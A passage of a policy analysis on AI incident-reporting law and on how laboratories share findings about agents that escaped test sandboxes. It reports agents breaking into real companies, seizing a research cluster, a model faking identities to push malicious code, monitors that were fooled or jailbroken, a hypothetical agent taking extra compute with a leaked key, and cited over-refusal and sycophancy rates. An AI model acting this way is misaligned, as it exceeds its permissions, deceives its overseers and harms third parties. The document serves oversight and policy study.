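Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies that develop one. The legislature would have to decide separately to change what counts as an incident.

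New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same result as California, because they use the same definition. Their shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents outside that definition. Slow disclosure wasn't the problem in July either, since OpenAI announced its role the day after it made the connection. A deadline would matter more for incidents that the victim hasn't publicised, such as the takeover of the German-language wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only months later, after press reports.

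OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI. This shows that the company thought a notice was sensible, but not that the law required one. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, and an unreleased model was responsible for nearly all of the attack.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might well have noticed a test environment with a way onto the internet. But OpenAI's agents went from their first message board to the attack in about two months, so a yearly audit could easily have missed the whole episode.

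### Why a company might prefer not to look

A company's duty to report begins when it knows something. The laws in New York and Illinois stop a company from ignoring facts it already has, but a company that never reads its transcripts will have fewer of those facts. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid incident reporting.

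A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a company that cares only about money is deciding whether to search its old records, and that it must disclose whatever it finds. It will search if

p(B + qP − D) > c

where

- *p* is the chance that the search finds an incident;
- *B* is what the company gains by finding it early, for example by repairing the fault before it causes more damage;
- *q* is the chance that outsiders would otherwise discover the incident;
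- *P* is the extra loss the company would suffer if they did, from lawsuits, fines and lost customers;
- *D* is the cost of disclosing the incident; and
- *c* is the cost of the search.

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.3, *B* $5 million, *q* 0.2, *P* $50 million and *c* $1 million. If disclosure costs $20 million, the left-hand side is 0.3 × (5 + 10 − 20), or −$1.5 million. The company would lose money on the search even if the search were free, so it doesn't look. Suppose a safe harbour, a legal promise to limit how anyone can use an honest report against the company, cuts the cost of disclosure to $5 million. The left-hand side becomes 0.3 × (5 + 10 − 5), or $3 million, which exceeds the $1 million cost of the search, so the company searches.

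With the other numbers unchanged, the company searches whenever disclosure costs less than about $11.7 million, so the safe harbour doesn't have to remove the whole cost. A legislature could also leave the cost of disclosure at $20 million and make outside discovery more likely. The company would then search once *q* rose above about 37%. Larger penalties work less well. Adding $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation, to *P* raises the expected value of searching by only $60,000. That figure assumes the penalty applies, but a company that never found an incident can argue that it never had anything to report.

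A direct duty to search changes the company's incentives more. In the example with no safe harbour, searching leaves the company $2.5 million worse off than not searching. If an auditor were certain to notice that it hadn't searched, any penalty above that amount would make searching cheaper.

The model doesn't account for companies that search and then hide the result, or that search only where they expect to find nothing. The risk of hidden results is one reason the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers. The model also leaves out other motives for searching. Anthropic searched in July 2026 with no safe harbour and no legal duty to do so. OpenAI's announcement had given Anthropic good reason to think that it might have the same problem and that someone else might discover it, which in the model means a higher *p* and a higher *q*.

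Still, a laboratory's disclosures can be used against it. The lawsuit by California's attorney general relies partly on cases that OpenAI itself reported to his office. He may be right to sue, but a lawyer at another laboratory could read the complaint as a warning about telling the state too much.

### How aviation and medicine protect people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

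The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts read the report, call the author if they have questions, remove identifying details, and add the account to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they send an alert.

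The FAA promises not to use reports made to NASA to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person has a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

People have sent NASA more than two million reports, so many are evidently willing to report under this protection. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't be used to measure how common a hazard is.

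Denmark provides better evidence on reporting. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers while promising them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The air traffic service says it received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Most of the increase presumably came from more reporting rather than more mistakes. The comparison can't separate the effect of the duty from that of the protection, but it does show that a legal duty to report doesn't always discourage people from reporting.

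American law protects the analysis of a medical error more than the person who made it. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send its analysis to a listed patient safety organisation, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The hospital's ordinary medical records get no such protection. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents are protected, particularly when state law already required the hospital to keep them.

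The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of the hospitals it studied worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% said that its feedback had helped prevent similar events, but nobody measured whether fewer patients came to harm. An earlier study by the same office found that staff had reported only 14% of harmful events to their hospitals' internal systems, often because they didn't think they had to report that kind of event. Fear is therefore not the only reason people don't report, and legal protection will do little for someone who doesn't recognise an incident. The study doesn't show that the privilege failed, because the patients had left hospital in October 2008, before the new organisations had got going.

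Each system would suit a different part of the problem at an AI laboratory. The aviation scheme suits an engineer who notices a near miss but fears the consequences of reporting it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers whether a regulator or another agency should run such a scheme. The aviation example supports choosing a body that can't issue fines. But it would be wrong to give a company immunity for a break-in merely because it reported it. The FAA excludes accidents and crimes for a similar reason.

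The medical rule fits the company's analysis of causes. Courts and victims would still have access to transcripts and network logs, but the developer's frank account of why its model misbehaved would not become evidence against it. Hugging Face could seek compensation, and OpenAI's engineers could still write down that someone had misread an alert. California's current law does much less. It keeps incident reports out of public-records requests, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, can read and use them.

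*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports liability safe harbours for developers that take part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give companies a financial reason to report, though someone would need a way to tell whether a company that reports nothing is withholding information or has nothing to report.

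### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted to a public software project is a good example of why. It was rejected, but the next person to receive such code might accept it. However, laboratories may have tens of thousands of flagged runs, and a regulator with a few staff couldn't read a separate report on each. Developers could report serious near misses individually and give totals for the rest, along with the number of runs.

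GovAI also recommends covering incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened there, so a law that covered only released products would miss the cases that prompted the debate.

It calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, the duty most clearly missing from the American laws. OpenAI largely kept control over the questions, the dates and the published text for itself. A law would have to give that control to the investigator or a public body, as American law does for the National Transportation Safety Board.

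Two of the recommendations concern evidence. GovAI wants more reliable attribution, or better ways to tell whose agent did something. A label that agents couldn't remove from their internet traffic might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Such a rule would probably have stopped OpenAI from wiping the agents' first message board when it rebuilt a server.

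GovAI suggests trialling safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A trial makes sense because little is known about how safe harbours affect companies, as opposed to individual pilots or nurses. Regulators could start with near misses, where there is no victim whose claim the protection might weaken, and see whether the number and quality of reports rise.

Finally, GovAI proposes that developers plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the changes, and that the lessons be shared across the industry. The follow-up is the valuable part, because repairs that look complete on paper can still fail, as OpenAI's repairs to its package server did after about two days.

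None of the seven headline recommendations would explicitly require companies to search old records. Better attribution would make outsiders more likely to discover an incident, and a safe harbour would make disclosing one less damaging to the company, so both would encourage searches. But a company with weak incentives could still decline to look. If lawmakers extend reporting to near misses without requiring searches, companies that do search will have more to disclose, which in the model above discourages searching.

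### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. While the bill was under discussion, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the state that California must remain an engine of American economic competitiveness. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to make the law stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to do so, and that the head of Hugging Face had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier.

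OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Developers would then have to look for incidents, at least from now on. But the company defines an incident narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The takeover of the German-language wiki probably would not, since the agents posted messages on a public site and no confidential information seems to have been involved. Nor would the agents' seizure of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was affected. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal systems throughout a model's development.

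Some observers doubt OpenAI's motives. A Business Insider journalist cited by The Next Web suggested that the company gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A bad motive wouldn't make the proposal worse, but it is a reason to examine the definition closely. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who has criticised OpenAI's conduct over the bill, still welcomed the request because many policymakers are surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

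The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it will monitor its models this way if the law doesn't change. The company would prefer a national law with mandatory safety standards, which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expects no sooner than early 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that federal legislation is unlikely in the near term and that the three state laws have in effect become a national standard.

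For now the federal government relies on companies' promises. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse to admit its auditor without breaking the law. All three states have provisions under which a developer could follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could also override the state rules with weaker ones.

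### The case against compulsion

A compulsory review can turn into paperwork. Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether a company has "substantially complied" with requirements that centre on a framework the company wrote, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. In California, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. A law could reduce the risk of empty paperwork by requiring developers to report results, such as how many runs they searched, how they chose them, and what share of deliberately planted cases the search found. That requirement would be harder to meet with good writing alone than a requirement to have a process.

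Mandatory reviews may also be less candid, because staff who know that a regulator will read their post-mortem may ask a lawyer to write it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supports a federal system built on voluntary reports, partly to keep officials informed without holding back useful products. People probably do write more freely when reporting is voluntary, but companies with the most to hide report the least. The Danish experience suggests that reporting can be both mandatory and frank if the law protects the people involved. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour combining mandatory and voluntary channels. The law could require a company to report the basic facts of a serious incident to a regulator, while its staff sent near misses and doubts to a separate body that can't punish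 anyone.

The cost to small companies is a weaker objection to the current laws. These laws apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and the heavier duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Reason Foundation defends this approach in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, though it thinks the definition of a frontier model needs work. Matias and Zhang object that a threshold based on computing power misses agents built on smaller, openly available models, which can also do serious damage. Requiring a full review from everyone who runs such an agent would be far too expensive, but requiring them to report incidents they already know about would be affordable.

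Leaks are a more serious concern. An incident report may describe an unrepaired flaw, and a government office that collected such reports from every laboratory would be an obvious target for hackers. The current laws limit this risk by requiring very little information. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. This would reveal little to an attacker, but it would also be little help to a regulator trying to understand the cause. Investigators can get the rest by examining the full records on the developer's premises, which is safer than copying them to a state database.

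The cost of a general duty to search everything would be hard to defend, given that Anthropic's second search had to start from 481 million transcripts. Lawmakers could instead require a search when something specific suggests a problem, such as the discovery that a sandbox was open or a safeguard was off, or a rival's report of an incident in a similar test. The developer would then have, say, 30 days to search the runs exposed to the same fault. Thirty days is realistic for a first pass, since Anthropic's July search took far less time. The developer would also need to state how it drew up the list of exposed runs, because Anthropic's first search went wrong at that step.

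## How findings pass between laboratories today

In the summer of 2026, other laboratories learned of the break-ins mainly through public announcements and from Irregular, the supplier whose tests several of them used. Laboratories also have channels for confidential exchange, but there is little public evidence that they used them to share this news.

### Open publication

The simplest way for a laboratory to share its findings is to publish them. The laboratory chooses what to describe, and competitors read it at the same time as everyone else. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. This is the clearest known case of one laboratory's disclosure leading another to find incidents it had missed.

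OpenAI's statement also influenced what Anthropic looked for. Anthropic says it searched for signs that Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. OpenAI revealed the two months of earlier misbehaviour only in August, according to Understanding AI, so anyone working from the July statement had little reason to look for message boards on internal servers.

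On 30 July Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. It is unclear how many did so in response. OpenAI and Meta disclosed further incidents within a week, but outside testers had found those incidents and told the companies. OpenAI was already investigating its own agents because of the Hugging Face attack. In the statements reported at the time, neither Meta nor Google mentioned a search like Anthropic's.

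Competitors also need enough detail to know whether a published fault could affect them. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) compares the summer's cases with one at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape the test. Anthropic's and Meta's models had an internet connection that had been left open by mistake. At Moonshot, the list of addresses the model could reach was too broad. A developer that read only that a model had escaped a test might fix one of these weaknesses and leave the other two.

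A transcript gives competitors far more information than a summary does. Anthropic has released the record of Mythos 5's attack, both on the code-sharing site GitHub and as a PDF, so that others can build on its analysis. Another laboratory could run its own monitors over the record to see whether the model's claims about a simulation fool them, as they fooled one of Anthropic's monitors. In July Anthropic held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. No competitor is publicly known to have used the released transcript, but Anthropic drew on OpenAI's published account when it built its simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

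### One supplier and four laboratories

Irregular built or ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real companies, so it could see a pattern that no single customer could. The order of events below comes from the companies' own accounts, Irregular's statements and press reports.

| Company | How it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found three incidents itself by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
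| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August, from OpenAI |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August, from Meta |
| Google | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |

The dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies themselves, but Meta's is less certain. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, quote Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access, but they do not say when Meta found out. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports Irregular's claim that it told the relevant developers in late July.

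None of these accounts describes a direct warning from one laboratory to another. Anthropic told Irregular, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's own models. Irregular says that it disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs after working with an unnamed customer, which is consistent with that order. OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular also told it about related incidents at other laboratories, but doesn't say which laboratories or whether it heard this before Anthropic's announcement.

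Irregular notified OpenAI privately only one day before Anthropic published. The notice's main advantage over Anthropic's announcement was that it was specific. The announcement could prompt readers to investigate, but Irregular could tell OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website. The model had mistaken the site for its fictional target, which had the same name, and had then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

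Irregular acknowledges that this coincidence of names affected several customers. Different companies' models had therefore attacked the same real target, while each developer could see only its own runs. Most of the break-ins found so far date from April and May, but nobody noticed them before July, so even with a better channel between them, the laboratories would have had no warning to share in the spring. If Anthropic had caught its January break-in at the time, it could have warned Irregular months before Google's model got out.

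Google waited longest to tell the public. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. The company reasoned that its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report. Google notified the authorities and made sure the three affected companies knew. But other developers could also have learned from the fact that Gemini found companies' credentials in public code and used them, whether or not the intrusion caused damage.

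In mid-August Irregular published an account that it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented publicly, though Irregular now says it had told the company about the problem weeks earlier. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the account did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular had already declined to say whether there were more cases beyond the three companies then known. A supplier may well feel that its customers should make their own announcements, but part of the pattern stayed hidden for another five weeks because one customer had not commented.

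The incidents all involved an internet connection in Irregular's environment that should have been closed. Irregular describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue that arose in a single test scenario, which oversimplifies them. The scenario with the coincidental name accounts for some of the break-ins, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.

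In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that the affair is mainly about how laboratories manage a supplier, and that a model that carries out attacks in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. The first claim is fair, since a closed connection would have prevented the break-ins. The second resembles the explanation that Anthropic had withdrawn ten days earlier.

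The models also seem to have behaved differently. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, and Antena 3 reports that, according to Google, it stopped when it realised the companies were real. None of Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs stopped for that reason. If both accounts are right, Google and Anthropic could learn something from the difference about how to train a model to stop. But when Anthropic reran its one encouraging case, the stop proved to be mostly luck, and nobody has published the same check on Gemini. Comparing the transcripts would be a good start. Irregular thinks companies should share such evidence only under a framework set up in advance. It lists this among the lessons of the affair, so it probably had no such framework in July.

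### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. The developers give it access, sometimes with safeguards turned off. AISI reports the problems it finds to the developer concerned and publishes some of them.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, took two, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

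Neither quotation gives the number of runs for each model, so the split can't be used to rank them. One of OpenAI's two cases shows what a shared tester can see. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another laboratory's agent had left publicly exposed, and tried to work out from the key how to reach a system inside the exercise. Neither developer could have reconstructed this from its own records alone. In the other case, Sol put a server holding attack code within reach of the public internet. The arrangement didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

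AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day, when OpenAI also published an account, so the companies and the public learned at almost the same time. AISI identified a possible cause in the instructions, which named systems that were off limits but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Other testers could use this finding at once. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI also changed its test procedures.

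The evaluation began on 25 July. By then Anthropic had found three break-ins, one of them by Mythos 5, and had stopped its own hacking tests. Its July account mentions notices on 27 July to Irregular and the affected organisations but none to AISI, so it is unclear from the account whether AISI had any warning. The answer would show whether a developer's private findings reach a government tester quickly enough to matter.

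Anthropic did not publish its own review of the AISI test until 23 October. According to the Associated Press, the review found that Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. An institute can report what a model did within days, but an explanation usually has to come from the company that can run the model again.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models with their developers. In 2025 it found flaws that would have let an attacker take control of an OpenAI agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI post, the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

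AISI worked with OpenAI in a similar way that year on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI says that the institute repeatedly attacked a prototype, which the company strengthened after each round, and that the two met about once a week. Both exercises improved OpenAI's product, but it is unclear how much of what CAISI and AISI learned reached its competitors.

### The Frontier Model Forum

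The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, supported by AI developers, whose job includes passing confidential findings between companies. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Moonshot AI is therefore not a member.

All the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement, which it announced in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

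- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action.

Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, and at first only members could see the information. The Forum says it had already arranged for researchers at other firms to be told about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The full agreement is not public, according to an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell what happens if a member withholds something.

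The 2026 break-ins fit these categories poorly. Irregular's open connection was a flaw in a test environment, whereas the first category covers flaws in models. Mythos 5's hacking might count as a capability of concern, but Irregular says that most frontier models could have broken into the poorly protected website. The worrying discovery was that models used an ordinary ability on unauthorised targets. A member could still have shared this, but it is not clear from the published categories that it should have.

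In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses, and planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. The update doesn't name any particular finding or give the number of members that contributed.

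In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers. The source is a business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, so the details are less certain than the Forum's own statements. Companies have good reason to cooperate on this, because they all lose when an outsider copies their models and none has to admit a mistake. A company that reports a break-in to its own model, however, suffers the embarrassment while its competitors get much of the benefit.

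In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company sends information to an authority after an event. The Forum also calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that the 2025 agreement had not removed every obstacle. Some obstacles are legal, including competition law.

No public account shows the Forum passing on a warning about the Hugging Face attack or Irregular's tests. This is weak evidence that it passed on none, since any warnings might have been confidential. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the Forum's three largest AI laboratories are now planning a standards body separate from the Forum.

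### Testing each other's models

Two laboratories can also exchange findings directly. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They swapped results to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings, then published them in parallel that August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters on its service for developers, because the filters would have interrupted the other's tests.

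An auditing agent, a version of Opus 4 that would also follow harmful instructions, did much of the work. Starting from 250 prompts, it invented users and situations and held long conversations with the tested model. A second copy of Opus 4 scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. For the misuse scores, the researchers averaged the results of about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with those of 250 longer ones.

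OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and often a simple request was enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and some came to endorse a simulated user's delusions after first suggesting that the person seek help. But o3's caution also led it to refuse inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

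Bowman and colleagues warn against precise comparisons because they knew their own models better than OpenAI's and had more access to them. They also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and their software did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. The scores depended heavily on which situations the auditing agent happened to explore.

Even so, the exchange gave each company the benefit of tests its own staff might not have thought of, and Anthropic says OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. A competitor might have thought of the kind of hacking exercise that Anthropic later admitted it had never run. Exchanging tests reveals how a public model behaves in new situations, but it cannot uncover what an unreleased model did in training last May, because each company keeps those records to itself.

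The 2025 exercise was a pilot, and it is unclear whether the companies have repeated it. But in September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said this had been under way for several weeks, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. Google's break-ins became public days later, and it is not known whether Google had already told the other two companies about them privately.

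### METR as a common assessor

Companies that will not share their records with one another may still share them with the same outsider. The main example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

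METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. Only METR saw the combined evidence. The companies learned about each other only what the public learned, although all four received a draft a week before publication.

METR took some of the report's 44 incidents from system cards and other public documents, some from cheating in its own tests, and some from private reports by the companies. The private reports are the best evidence that this route can reveal findings a company would not have announced itself. However, it can only reveal what the company knows. Anthropic's January break-in had already happened when METR was collecting information, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

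METR's main conclusion was that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. The report also included findings from a researcher who had tested Anthropic's defences from the inside. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists some of the weaknesses he found: agents had very broad permissions, some cloud computing jobs ran outside the monitoring, and the monitors were easy to jailbreak. Any developer can check its own systems for these faults without learning anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

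No participant could veto METR's industry-wide report, which gave METR more freedom than it had in some of its single-company work. But a company could withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the report lost some interesting supporting details this way.

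METR also softened the report by trying not to invite comparisons between the companies and by leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not especially relevant. This restraint is understandable, because METR needs the companies to keep working with it, but it makes the report less useful to a competitor. An engineer who reads that agents at some company evaded a monitor would want to know what kind of monitor it was and how similar it is to their own company's.

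METR tentatively plans a second round for late 2026. By then, each of the four companies will have at least one break-in to report from the summer's reviews. If METR keeps the pilot's terms, a company could still withdraw without the public knowing.

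## Sharing findings without exposing trade secrets

A laboratory can often tell its competitors what went wrong, and how to look for it, without revealing how it trains its models. But an incident report usually contains both facts that are safe to share with any competitor and trade secrets, so the laboratory has to separate them before it decides who may read each part.

### Which findings to share

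| Finding | Use to other laboratories | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | High, as a guide to what to search for | Low |
| Conditions that triggered it | High, as a guide to which runs to search | Low to moderate, since they can reveal how tests or training tasks work |
| Signs that detect it | High | Moderate, and attackers can use them too |
| Fixes to sandboxes and permissions | High | Low |
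| Fixes to training | High | High |
| Transcripts | Very high | Anywhere from low to very high |
| Other training details | High for finding causes, low for finding incidents | Very high |
| Capability scores | Low | High until the model's release |

OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack gave little more than the type of failure and the conditions that led to it, but that was enough for Anthropic to begin its search. Capability scores are much less useful for fixing such failures. A company can fix a flaw in its sandbox without knowing how well a competitor's model hacks, but it would have a strong commercial interest in the score of a model that is months from release.

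Transcripts are the hardest material to classify. Anthropic could release the record of Mythos 5's attack, but a transcript from training may show the task, the grader's response and the model's raw reasoning, and a competitor could train its own model on all three. METR puts internal incidents and training methods in its most sensitive class of data, and hidden reasoning one class below. That is a sensible default for an organization that holds several companies' secrets, but laboratories that used it to decide what to share would withhold the type of failure along with the training method. Classifying a report sentence by sentence takes longer but allows them to share more of it.

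In a 2024 IAPS paper on responsible reporting, Noam Kolt and nine co-authors proposed that developers send details of training and deployment only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and protective measures would go to other developers and independent experts as well as governments. An incident report for competitors would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

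The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap, because an advanced method for making a model behave well is both a protective measure and a valuable capability. Its treatment of dangerous abilities would also give rivals evidence that a model can find software flaws or plan over long periods, which is close to what a competitor most wants to know about an unreleased model. A laboratory could usually give sufficient warning by saying that a model has passed an agreed danger level, without disclosing its score.

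### One incident, three reports

In a hypothetical incident, a laboratory is training an unreleased model to speed up slow programs, but an error makes some tasks require a speed that no program can reach. After hundreds of failed attempts, the model finds an access key in a log file. It uses the key to log in to the system that allocates computing power and gives its own run 64 extra processors. Staff find the same behaviour in 31 of 28,000 runs.

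A public version could be two sentences long: "An agent with an impossible performance target used an access key from a log file to give itself more computing power. Developers should check whether their agents can read working keys in logs." A competitor could make that check the same day. It would learn almost nothing about the laboratory that published the finding, but it also wouldn't know how common the behaviour was or how to search for past cases.

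A version for other laboratories would add that the behaviour followed a long series of failures and appeared in about one run in 1,000. It would describe the sign to search for, a login to the allocation system from a machine that runs agents, followed by a jump in the number of processors. It would also say that the laboratory fixed the problem by making keys expire within minutes and letting agents report a task as impossible, and that the next 20,000 runs contained no cases. A competitor could use this to write a search and judge the repair, because the old rate would have produced about 22 cases in 20,000 runs. But the competitor would also learn that the laboratory trains agents on long optimisation tasks, and roughly on what scale. Writing "more than 10,000 runs" would hide some of the scale and still be convincing, since the old rate would have produced about 11 cases in 10,000.

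The full version contains the transcripts, the reward formula, the list of tasks, a checkpoint and the model's scores. An investigator could use it to rerun the model and test whether the impossible tasks caused the behaviour, but a rival could use it to copy the training environment, estimate the size of the computing cluster and see how strong the next model will be. So this version should stay on the laboratory's premises, where outside investigators can read it.

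Rewriting reports takes skill, and companies in other fields find it difficult. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a study of how security teams produce and share threat reports, 17 of 18 practitioners said it was a challenge to keep private information out of shared reports. Fourteen thought AI could help find and remove it, but for sharing tasks in general, 14 also lacked confidence that AI would do the work correctly. A model could reasonably prepare the shorter versions if a person checked each one before it was shared. Each version should also state whether it omits anything that would change a reader's conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

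### Aviation's pooled flight data

Competitors may not want to send even the middle version directly to one another. They could instead use a trusted intermediary, a body that receives confidential findings from several competitors and returns only what all of them may see.

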